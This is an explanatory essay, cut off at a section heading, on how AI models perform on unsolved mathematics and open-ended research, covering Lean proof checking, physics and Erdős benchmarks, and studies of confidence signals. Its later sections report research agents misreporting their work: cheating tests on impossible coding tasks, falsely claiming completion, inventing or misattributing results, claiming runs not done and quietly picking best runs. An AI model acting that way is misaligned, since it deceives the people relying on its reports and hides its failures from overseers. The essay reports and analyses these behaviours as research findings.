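On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematics. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

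After an earlier attempt in August, Anthropic reported that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis but had found a smaller new result, and that it recommended having a human number theorist validate the findings. A failed attempt at an open problem is therefore weak evidence that it will stay out of reach for long.

Famous successes don't show how often models succeed, because people seldom publish failed attempts. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured a success rate for theoretical physics. They collected 50 unpublished calculations from experts, each with a numerical answer that is hard to guess. Most would take a world expert about a day or less. Five agents (models with tools, such as code execution) tried every problem once with web search and once without. The table shows how many problems each agent solved.

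| | With web search | Without web search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, meaning that known techniques can extend an existing result to a new answer. Web search made little difference even though many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers, which suggests that the models had memorised much of that literature. The results therefore show that models can combine memorised methods to reach answers they had not memorised, but not how well they do when a problem needs a new method.

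Several of the wrong answers look like edge errors. One problem asked for a calculation in four-dimensional spacetime. Physicists had published the five-dimensional version, and Gemini and GLM used its formulas unchanged. On another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 used starting data from a related paper instead of the data the problem specified. It made this error only when it had web search, so a closely related source can mislead a model much as a memorised riddle can.

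The researchers also marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong at first. When they went back to the experts who had contributed the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and Astra's answers turned out to be right. Mistakes in an answer key become a problem once models calculate as well as the person who wrote it.

### How a proof checker works

A proof checker doesn't need an answer key. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. An ordinary proof skips steps that an expert reader can fill in, but every step of a formal proof must follow from an axiom, a definition or an earlier theorem by a rule the checker can apply. The checker rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

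Lean users don't have to start from the axioms each time because they can build on Mathlib, Lean's library of verified mathematics. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives Mathlib as the main reason for using Lean. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that users have to trust only a small part of Lean, called the kernel, which every proof has to pass.

The kernel doesn't depend on how anyone found a proof, so a model can try thousands of bad ideas and waste only computing time. A less reliable check doesn't allow this. Suppose a share *p* of a model's attempts are right, and the check accepts all of these along with a share *f* of the wrong ones. Then:

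share of accepted attempts that are right = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) *f*)

If 1% of attempts are right, and the check accepts all of those and 5% of the wrong ones, only about 17% of the accepted attempts are right. More attempts don't raise that share, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion. If the check accepts no wrong attempts, every accepted attempt is right, however rare success is. A model with a 1% chance of finding a valid proof on each attempt would then have a 99% chance of finding at least one in 500 independent attempts.

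Being able to check answers makes it worthwhile to pay for many attempts. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested models on 492 open conjectures about number sequences, written as Lean statements. The models resolved 147 with a budget of $50 per conjecture, and the researchers estimated that the best models would resolve about 216 at $200. Checking is quick by comparison. According to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, one independent checker accepted the full Riemann proof in less than 28 minutes.

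### False proofs that look right

Without a formal proof, a person has to check the argument, and a false proof can be convincing. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave GPT-5 five new problems from their own field, combinatorial optimization, along with one or two related papers for each. They had expected that a strong student could solve each problem within a day. GPT-5 produced nearly correct proofs for three. Its proofs for the other two looked plausible until the researchers examined the details and found deep flaws.

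One of the two problems concerned an algorithm that builds a good set of items one at a time. The attached paper analysed the algorithm under one constraint on which items can go together, and the problem was to analyse it under two. The paper's argument compares the algorithm's choices with the best possible set, which has *k* items. Each time the algorithm picks an item, the argument removes one from the best set to make room, so *k* − *i* items remain after *i* rounds.

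With two constraints, the argument may have to remove two items per round, which leaves *k* − 2*i* items after *i* rounds. GPT-5 removed two items but counted as if it had removed one. If the best set has ten items, its proof assumes that six are left after four rounds, when there may be only two. The rest of the proof relies on that count. In a list of "sanity checks", GPT-5 claimed that its result agreed with the published one when there is only one constraint.

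In the other false proof, GPT-5 dropped a factor smaller than 1 from the right-hand side of an inequality. That step is invalid because it can turn a true inequality into a false one, as when 5 ≥ 0.5 × 8 becomes 5 ≥ 8. A proof checker would have rejected the step, but a human reader can miss it among several pages of correct algebra.

The counting error resembles an edge error, because GPT-5 followed a familiar argument past the point where it holds. Feldman and Karbasi's explanation is instead that the model struggled to combine ideas from more than one proof. Two failures by one model aren't enough to show which explanation is right, and later models are much stronger than GPT-5.

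### Correct answers to the wrong problem

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of conjectures, which a public website collects. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind built on Gemini, on the 700 that the site still listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia checks its own proofs in ordinary language, not with the formal proof checker Lean. It returned 212 answers as potentially correct, and mathematicians could give a clear verdict on 200 of them.

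| Verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Valid, but not for the problem Erdős intended | 50 | 25% |
| Valid for the intended problem, but already solved in the literature | 8 | 4% |
| Valid for the intended problem and apparently new | 5 | 2.5% |

More than two thirds of the answers that passed Aletheia's own check were false, which shows that an unreliable check gives little protection against false answers when most attempts fail. The 13 answers in the last two rows include both new solutions and old ones that Aletheia found in the literature, as *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out, so 13 in 700 is not a success rate.

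Some of these "open" problems were probably within the model's training knowledge. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that one of the eight, problem 397, had appeared in a 2012 test for selecting China's olympiad team. Feng and colleagues warn that a model may reproduce a solution from its training text without tracking or citing the source.

The most common cause of the 50 valid answers to unintended problems was a technical term with two accepted meanings. Aletheia had not received the website's definitions and used the wrong one. In other cases, the problem was too easy because the website had copied it incorrectly or Erdős had left out a condition. Problem 75 was not trivial as written, and the website had copied it accurately from one of Erdős's papers. After Aletheia solved it, outside experts pointed out that Erdős's own wording was flawed.

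In these cases, Aletheia answered a question that the wording allowed but not the one Erdős had in mind, whereas models given altered riddles ignored the wording and answered the question they knew. Some of the 50 may not count as the model's errors, since a mathematician who saw only the written statement might have given the same answers. But they still made a great deal of work for the experts. Feng and colleagues spent longer finding out whether solutions were new and addressed the intended problem than checking whether they were correct.

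Keeping only valid answers also makes this kind of error more common among those that remain. Suppose 10 of 100 problem statements contain a mistake that makes them easy. If a model solves 9 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90, half of its valid solutions answer a faulty statement.

Feng and colleagues counted 187 answers that did not solve the intended problem. Of these, 137 (73%) were flawed and 50 (27%) were valid answers to a different problem. A perfect proof checker would reject all the flawed answers, so the only errors left would be the 50 valid answers to the wrong problem. These would make up 79% of the accepted answers.

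That calculation is idealised, because nobody translated the 200 answers into Lean. Translating them would require choosing one meaning for each ambiguous term, which would prevent some of the errors and might introduce others. The numbers also come only from problems listed as open, so we can't tell from them whether errors on familiar problems would divide differently. They do support the narrower conclusion that, among new questions, a reliable check changes which errors remain as well as how many.

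### Did the proof establish the right statement?

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement means what mathematicians think it means. For example, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the website's wording of the problem was vague and Erdős's intention unclear when AI systems attempted it. People had to decide which version of the problem was worth proving before the AI systems produced a Lean proof.

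The Riemann hypothesis was a much easier case, because Mathlib already contained a statement of it that experts in Lean and number theory had examined carefully. The Lean and Mathlib communities put this statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement. Few obscure conjectures have a statement that so many experts have checked.

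The communities also had to rule out problems with the proof itself. Sutherland found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because the author of a Lean file can add axioms. If someone declared the hardest step of a proof to be an axiom, the theorem would still be unproved even if every other step were correct.

Bugs in the checker are another risk. Breitner reports that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, and that people briefly found more bugs than usual in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Lean's developers recommend running several independent checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Breitner wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, and that checker comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

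Readers can easily overestimate what a paper's Lean code proves. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, looked at 290 theorems that came with such code. For about 38 of them, or 13%, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem.

One of those papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could believe that a computer had checked the whole proof. According to Xena, three of the papers without code have since been retracted because of a sign error, which is the kind of mistake a proof checker catches.

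### Tasks that have no solution

When a task can't be done, the right response is to say so. A sound proof checker gives strong protection against false claims of success, because a false theorem has no valid proof. To appear successful, a model would have to change the statement, add an axiom or exploit a bug. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in the proof checker Lean without being told to.

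Software tests are a weaker check, because they compare a program's output with the expected output in only a limited number of cases. If a programmer asks for a function that adds two numbers, but one of the tests wrongly expects 2 + 2 to equal 5, no correct function can pass that test. A model can cheat by writing a function that adds correctly except when both numbers are 2, or by editing the test.

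*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites two company figures on how models behave when given impossible coding tasks. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. The two rates aren't comparable, because one counts attempts to cheat and the other counts false reports. Both models are several versions old as of late 2026, so newer versions may behave differently.

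Running the tests exposes a model that claims to have finished when its code fails. If the model has cheated to pass the tests, someone has to read the code or notice that the task was impossible. False reports are harder to expose in open-ended research, where there may be no test to run.

Bowkis and colleagues write that such cheating appears to get worse on harder tasks, with impossible tasks as the extreme case. This is plausible because a model that can solve a task has less need to cheat. But a rate measured only on impossible tasks doesn't show how cheating changes with difficulty, and an impossible task may not look difficult. When Golsefid gave models school mathematics problems with impossible premises, most simply did the calculation.

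Models can also make the opposite error and reject solvable problems as impossible. Without web search, GPT-6 Astra did this with two of the physics problems in *TheoPhysEval*, though it solved both when it could search. Training a model to say more readily that it can't solve a problem could therefore make it give up on problems it can solve.

In mathematics, a model can sometimes support a claim of impossibility with a proof. A proof checker can verify a disproof in the same way as a proof. On one of the three problems that GPT-5 nearly solved, its result refuted a conjecture that Feldman and Karbasi had made. They had left the conjecture out of the prompt, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-5 would have rejected it if asked to prove it.

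## How do agents fail at research that has no answer key?

When an AI agent works on a research question that nobody has answered and no proof checker can settle, it usually produces a paper that looks finished but claims more than its experiments support. Agents overstate real results more often than they make results up. Many errors are mismatches between the paper and the agent's files, so a reader with access to those files could catch them without knowing the answer to the research question.

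### Papers that look finished

Even without an answer key, a grader can check whether a paper meets conditions that an expert set in advance. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested research agents this way in *Into the Unknown*. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to existing papers. As far as they knew, nobody had published any of these. One was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

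Nine agents attempted all 15 follow-ups. For each one, the agent received the original paper with its code and data, a description of the follow-up, and every condition the agent's own paper had to meet. The agents had internet access and no time limit. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it for up to five rounds to review and improve its work.

Each paper had to meet three conditions. For integrity, its claims had to match the agent's code and logs. For completeness, the agent had to hand in all the required files, such as training logs and a plan written before the final tests. For sufficiency, the work had to reach the standard the scientist had set. GPT-6 Astra graded each of the 135 papers four times. The table shows how many of each agent's 15 papers passed.

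| | Integrity | Completeness | Sufficiency | Share of integrity criteria passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 1 | 0 | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 0 | 0 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Each of the other six agents | 0 | 0 | 0 | 54% to 67% |

No paper met all three conditions, and 114 failed on integrity. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done. Many papers had more than one of these faults.

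Claude Fable 5 left such a gap in one of its submissions. The agent planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two parameter values, 6 and 7, but its launch program included these families only at 7. It then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had run, but copied the list of experiments from the launch program instead of the plan. The check reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments had never started. The agent relied on this check in later reviews, so the experiments stayed missing.

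A paper can also fall short without misleading anyone. In another submission, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method for modelling the forces between atoms. The method beat the existing one in one test but did worse when fitted to the full data and on all three additional materials. The agent acknowledged these results and wrote its paper around them instead of going back to improve the method.

The integrity figures look worse partly because a paper had to pass every one of about 18 criteria. An agent that passed each criterion 90% of the time, independently, would pass all 18 in only 15% of its papers (0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.15). At 98%, it would do so in about 70%. This compounding roughly explains the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. It doesn't account for the low scores of the six weakest agents, none of which had a paper that passed even 90% of the integrity criteria.

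GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the best-scoring agent, which raises the concern that it favored its own papers. When a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, regraded 30 of the papers, it passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Both judges found the fewest integrity failures in papers by OpenAI's agents. The number 114 therefore depends on the judge, while the finding that OpenAI's agents did best has somewhat better support. The conclusion that the papers missed the scientists' goals is also supported by scientists who read some of the papers without knowing which agent had written them. The automatic grades matched all 41 of their criticisms about whether the papers had achieved the follow-up.

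### Invented numbers and misplaced numbers

When a number contradicts the records, the agent might have invented it or attached a real result to the wrong experiment. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, tried to distinguish the two. They took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and searched the agents' files for the source of each. Forty-five were settings or other numbers that did not report a result. Of the remaining 211, they traced 158 to the right result and judged 53 unsupported.

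Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the agent's files as the result of something else, and 6 did not appear at all. The sample contained too many numbers that were easy to trace. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed in this way. The table gives four examples.

| What the paper reported | What the number was in the agent's files |
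| --- | --- |
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | The standard deviation from a different experiment |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The fidelity of the baseline method |
| An error of 0.144 for a control | The error of a different version of the model |
| An overhead factor of 1.57 | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds |

The first three look like real misattributions, because an agent could easily confuse one result with a related one. The fourth could be a coincidence, where the agent invented 1.57 or calculated it without saving the result, and the same digits happened to appear in a timing log.

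Such coincidences could be common because an agent's files contain so many numbers. In another test, Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of about 1,350 numbers from the papers, and about 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the files. An invented number would therefore usually match something too, and the researchers might have counted it as misattributed. They did check where each number came from, and only a few matched an unrelated line such as a timer, so misattribution is probably the more common fault, though the 81% figure may be too high.

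The six missing numbers don't prove fabrication either, because some came from earlier publications and the agent may have calculated others while writing. Nobody can tell from the files alone whether an agent made up a particular number.

The comparison also covers only numbers, but half of the 135 papers claimed work that the agent had not done. This is fabrication even if every number in the paper is real. The false claims were often small. One paper claimed ten repetitions of an experiment when the agent had run nine, and another claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe such papers as reporting work that resembles what the agent did. Signs of deliberate cheating were rare, and only 1% of the checks for results typed directly into the code found such results.

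A chatbot that doesn't know a person's birthday can only guess or decline, but a research agent can run an experiment to get the evidence it lacks. This may be why the unsupported numbers in an agent's papers are so often real numbers that it put in the wrong place when reporting its findings.

### Overstated results are more common than invented ones

A larger collection of runs shows a similar pattern. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoResearchEval, a benchmark of 100 tasks made from published papers in seven scientific fields. Most tasks described what researchers in the field believed and what remained unexplained, but left out the paper's conclusion. Eight agents attempted each task once, for a total of 800 runs.

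Experts read complete runs and grouped the failures they found into 45 patterns. An AI judge then looked for these patterns in all 800 runs, with access to each agent's code, data and logs. The table shows seven of the patterns. The last column gives the lowest and highest counts among the agents, each out of 100 runs.

| Failure pattern | Runs, out of 800 | Range across agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
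| Noticing a serious flaw and not fixing it | 660 | 60 to 92 |
| Overclaiming or hiding negative results | 625 | 69 to 88 |
| Drawing a conclusion that the results do not support | 620 | 72 to 81 |
| Writing code that differs from the described method | 577 | 54 to 87 |
| Inventing methods or citations in the report | 312 | 14 to 66 |
| Inventing sources or using data of unknown origin | 211 | 13 to 61 |
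| Inventing results | 125 | 3 to 36 |

Agents invented results in 125 runs and overclaimed in five times as many. That count of 125 leaves out invented methods and citations, which appeared in 312 runs. Some runs belong to both groups, so adding 125 and 312 would count them twice.

Agents differed much more in how often they invented results than in how often they overclaimed. Claude Opus 4.8 invented results in 3 of its 100 runs and overclaimed in 86, while Qwen3.7 Max invented results in 36 and overclaimed in 80. An agent that rarely invents results may still overclaim routinely, and a test for invented results alone would miss most of its errors.

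The totals are less reliable than the comparisons because the judge had a quota. An automatic check normally required each analysis to list at least 28 problems, including at least three in the agent's writing and three in its review of its own work. If the check rejected an analysis, the judge had to find at least five more problems. The judge also had to give evidence for each problem, which limits padding, but a judge that must find three writing problems in every report will often find overclaiming. The quota can't explain why overclaiming was twice as common as invented methods and citations, since both count as writing problems.

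### Noticing a flaw and leaving it

In the most common pattern, an agent identified a serious flaw in its work but submitted the same conclusion anyway. In these runs the agent had already written down what was wrong, so the error differs from missing a flaw, which shows a lack of knowledge or attention.

In one run with this kind of error, the agent had to predict how much energy a building's heating and cooling would use. It reported that a simple model's error was 22.4% lower than a neural network's. But the neural network had barely learned anything. Its R², a score that is 0 for always predicting the average and 1 for perfect predictions, was only 0.076, and the agent noted that such networks normally score above 0.6. Outperforming a network this poor is little evidence that the simple model is good. In its own review, the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable", yet the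 abstract still opened with the 22.4%. Retraining the network or adding a simple comparison would have taken little work.

Fei and colleagues conclude that agents lack a "metacognitive loop", the ability to check their own work, act on what they find and question their approach. That may be right, but their instructions also encouraged this pattern. They told every agent to write its report first, then add a review naming the weakest point in the argument and the evidence that would change the verdict. The review step did not ask for the weakness to be fixed, so an agent could follow the instructions exactly and leave a known flaw in place. The 660 runs don't show how often agents would ignore flaws they found unprompted. Fei and colleagues are also less certain of their counts for this group of patterns than for the others, because the judge has to interpret the agent's reasoning.

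### What happens when the first ideas fail

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied fewer runs in much more depth. They had an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 try to answer the central question of each of two unpublished papers on AI. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credit for computing. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as they would submissions to a leading conference.

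Both authors rejected the agent's paper, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents could handle the technical work. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. Their first hypotheses were reasonable, and both authors said these resembled their own early ideas. The agents' problems began when these hypotheses failed.

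Kirgis and colleagues identify five causes of failure, including poor judgement about what counts as good enough evidence. In one project, an agent had to work out how to detect when new data differ from a model's training data. It tried six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours, and then argued that the model's internal signals could not be used to detect the difference. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

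The second cause is that agents don't respond creatively to problems, and the third is that they don't abandon approaches that don't work. Both agents had an AI reviewer that read their drafts, and over fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. It made some of the same criticisms that the human experts made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which made the papers more honest but no more interesting. Neither agent started again with a new approach, although both had the time and money to do so.

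The other two causes are poor awareness of resources and a tendency to forget instructions. Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. In one project, the agent had planned to explore ideas for about 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both papers exceeded the length limit in the agents' instructions.

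When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, most of these problems returned. That agent misjudged its resources in the opposite way, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days. Two questions and a handful of runs are enough to show that these failures occur, but too few to show how common they are. The human graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues have published much of the material so that others can check the verdicts.

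### Choosing the best run and expecting an effect

A paper can mislead even when every number in it is real and belongs to the right experiment. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports an example. Two models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed, without having seen the human method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

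The agents' reports made these results look better. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues' summary of the study, the agents did many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Their transcripts show they were aware of doing this. Without the selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

Picking the best run makes a method look better than it is because training results vary by chance. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one, and both average 70% accuracy with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of 20 runs will score about 71.9% on average, which looks like a gain of nearly two points. A reader who checked the agent's files would find that score where the paper said it was, and could catch the error only by knowing about the other 19 runs.

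An agent can also distort research earlier, when it chooses what to test. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026) describes a survey that invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints to judge ideas that language models had developed from their papers. No model proposed a null hypothesis, which predicts no effect or relationship, unless someone asked for one. Human scientists proposed null hypotheses more freely.

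A model that expects an effect in every experiment may treat its absence as a problem to explain away. The survey did not test this, and the agents Kirgis and colleagues studied readily reported negative results. But those agents began with positive hypotheses and turned to negative ones only after their experiments failed. Testing whether an effect is absent requires a different design from the start, usually with enough data to rule out a small effect.

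The survey also found that models without a reasoning mode tended to suggest similar ideas, while reasoning models covered a wider range. The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own and seemed likely to be true, so their ratings are a poor guide to originality. Training a model on such ratings might make it more conventional.

### Does novelty cause these errors?

None of these studies gave the same agent the same long task with and without a known answer, so none measures the effect of novelty. In Epoch AI's test, which comes closest, two newer models that had already learned the human training method did better than the two that had not, though neither fully solved the task. But the newer models may also have been more capable, which could explain the difference.

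Long tasks are another possible cause, since they give an agent more chances to lose track of its records. In the 135 follow-up papers, longer runs had more integrity failures, but that link almost vanished when Alfaqeeh and colleagues controlled for the agent and the problem, because weaker agents tended to run for longer. Every task in the study was long, with typical runs lasting from just over an hour to almost a day, so the result doesn't show how the same agents would do on short tasks.

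There is better evidence that weak checking lets errors through. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found that the agent checked its own work too leniently in 58. In Kirgis and colleagues' two projects, the main agent gave tasks to helper agents and had explicit instructions to verify what they sent back. The helpers invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five.

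Three of the studies tested Claude Opus 4.8, with very different results. All 15 of its follow-up papers failed on integrity, and it overclaimed in 86 of its 100 AutoResearchEval runs. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misreporting in its two six-day projects. The questions in those projects were at least as new, so novelty alone can't explain the difference. The instruction to verify results may have helped, but the studies also used different software and different standards. Grading against a strict list of criteria will catch small mismatches that a researcher reading the logs might overlook or forgive.

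Requiring a finished paper could also contribute to these failures. Kirgis and colleagues point out that their agents could not decline to produce a paper, which may have pushed one of them towards its weak negative result. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" have a similar effect, as do impossible coding tasks, where some models claim success. An agent allowed to submit a short note saying that its approach had failed would have less reason to overclaim. None of the studies tested this by giving some agents that option.

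Many of the reporting errors would probably occur on familiar questions as well. An agent can claim ten repetitions after running nine whether or not anyone knows the answer. People make similar mistakes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite an automated check of psychology papers that found at least one inconsistent statistic in about half of them. Novelty more plausibly explains the failures of judgement. The agents' first ideas were close to those of experts, perhaps because their training text contained many similar ideas. Once those ideas had failed, the agents had to decide whether to collect better data, change the question or start again, and on an unsolved problem there is less past work to guide that choice.

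The follow-up papers could be used to test roughly whether unfamiliar material makes agents misreport their work. Eight of the original papers appeared in 2024 or earlier and are probably in training data, while the other seven date from 2026. If unfamiliarity matters, the same agents should fail more integrity criteria on the 2026 group. A difference would need careful interpretation, because the two groups cover different subjects and the follow-ups were new in both.

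## Can a model tell that it has passed the edge of its knowledge?

A model can partly tell that it has passed the edge of its knowledge. When it has nothing stored about the subject of a question, its internal activations usually differ from those behind a well-informed answer, and repeated attempts often give different answers. But users can seldom tell from the wording of a single answer that the model lacks the knowledge. All of these signals are weaker when a model has learned something related to the question and still gets it wrong.

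### How to score a warning signal

A confidence signal is calibrated if its numbers match how often the model is right. Calibration alone doesn't make the signal useful. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use that number to find its errors.

Researchers therefore also measure how well a signal ranks answers, usually with AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"). This is the chance that the signal rates a randomly chosen error as more doubtful than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting as half. A perfect signal scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means that errors tend to look safer than correct answers, so the signal is misleading.

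A signal can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated. If a model reports 99% confidence whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong, its AUROC is a perfect 1, even if most of its answers are wrong. AUROC also doesn't depend on how common errors are, so it can't show how many flagged answers would be false alarms.

### What models say about their confidence

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models and classified the wording of the answers by hand. The models used a hedge such as "I think" or "might" in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones.

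Hedges help little in telling wrong answers from correct ones. If a random wrong answer is paired with a random correct one, only the wrong answer has a hedge in about 22% of pairs (0.247 × 0.889), and only the correct one does in about 8% (0.753 × 0.111). The other 70% are ties. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of about 0.57. The study's figure is 0.56, on a scale that also separates plain statements from emphatic ones.

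The models also received each question with its subject removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" About a third of the time, the models asked for the missing information or declined to answer. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. But they hedged in 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions, compared with 22.3% for complete ones, a difference small enough to be chance. The models mentioned that something was missing or said what they had assumed in only 27 of their 471 answers to incomplete questions.

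The models ran with thinking switched off or at its lowest setting, so models that think before answering may do better. An incomplete question also differs from one beyond a model's knowledge. Sadi and colleagues planned 30 questions about events after the models' training cutoffs but did not run them.

Asking a model how confident it is doesn't solve the problem. Wang and Lu compared several ways of recognising unanswerable questions in small, older models. The models' stated confidence identified only 16% to 30% of these questions, depending on the question set. A measure of how widely a model spread its probability over possible words identified 57% to 78%, but it correctly classified only 61% to 80% of the answerable questions, compared with 96% to 99% for stated confidence. Part of the difference therefore comes from the probability measure labelling more questions unanswerable, whether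 or not they are. The average of the two rates is still higher for the probability measure, at 67% to 70% compared with 56% to 63%.

Models may also be worst at catching their own errors in the areas they know least about. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) found that models detected a larger share of false sentences in areas where they answered more questions correctly.

Training can improve how models express confidence, including when they say "I don't know." But a model that usually declines questions about recent news, as Claude Sonnet 4 did, may still miss gaps in its older knowledge.

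### Asking the same question again

A user can ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Automating this check is difficult because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different texts with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore compared meanings instead of words in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

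Their method has the model answer a question ten times with some randomness. Another language model then compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*)

Here *P*(*c*) is the probability of meaning *c*. The full method calculates it from the probabilities the model gives each answer. A simpler version, which performs about as well, uses the share of the ten answers in each group. The table applies the simpler version to made-up cases.

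| Ten answers to one question | Semantic entropy |
| --- | --- |
| The correct answer ten times | 0 |
| One answer six times and another four times | 0.67 |
| Ten different answers | 2.30 |
| The same wrong answer ten times | 0 |

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors, and they warn that it does not help when a model is systematically wrong. The method catches a model that invents a new birthday on every attempt, which gets the highest score in the table, but a model that always repeats the same misconception gets 0, the same score as a model that is always right.

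Across six models from 2023 and five sets of questions, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy measured over the exact wording. Grouping answers by meaning can cause false alarms. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes gave the year and sometimes the full date. The method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

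Tan and colleagues also tested several signals separately on errors that varied between attempts and errors that repeated every time. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across four models and two question sets. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input.

| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
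| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.69 to 0.79 |

Semantic entropy's score drops sharply almost by definition, since the researchers selected the repeated errors for their lack of variation. The score can fall below 0.5 because correct answers sometimes vary a little. The other rows are more informative because none of those signals measures agreement between attempts, yet they all got worse. Errors that repeat must therefore resemble correct answers in other ways too.

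Probes scored higher on repeated errors when they read the activations of a second model as it processed the first model's answer. The range of scores rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93 when the probes were trained and tested on the same question set. Different models often repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen repeated an error.

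Semantic entropy did somewhat worse in *HalluScan* (2026), which tested small models using five answers per question. Its AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.71. Even that is surprisingly high, because TruthfulQA targets popular misconceptions, which should lead a model to repeat the same wrong answer. But the models got 93% of the questions wrong, so many of their errors were probably guesses rather than learned misconceptions.

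### Activations that mark unknown names

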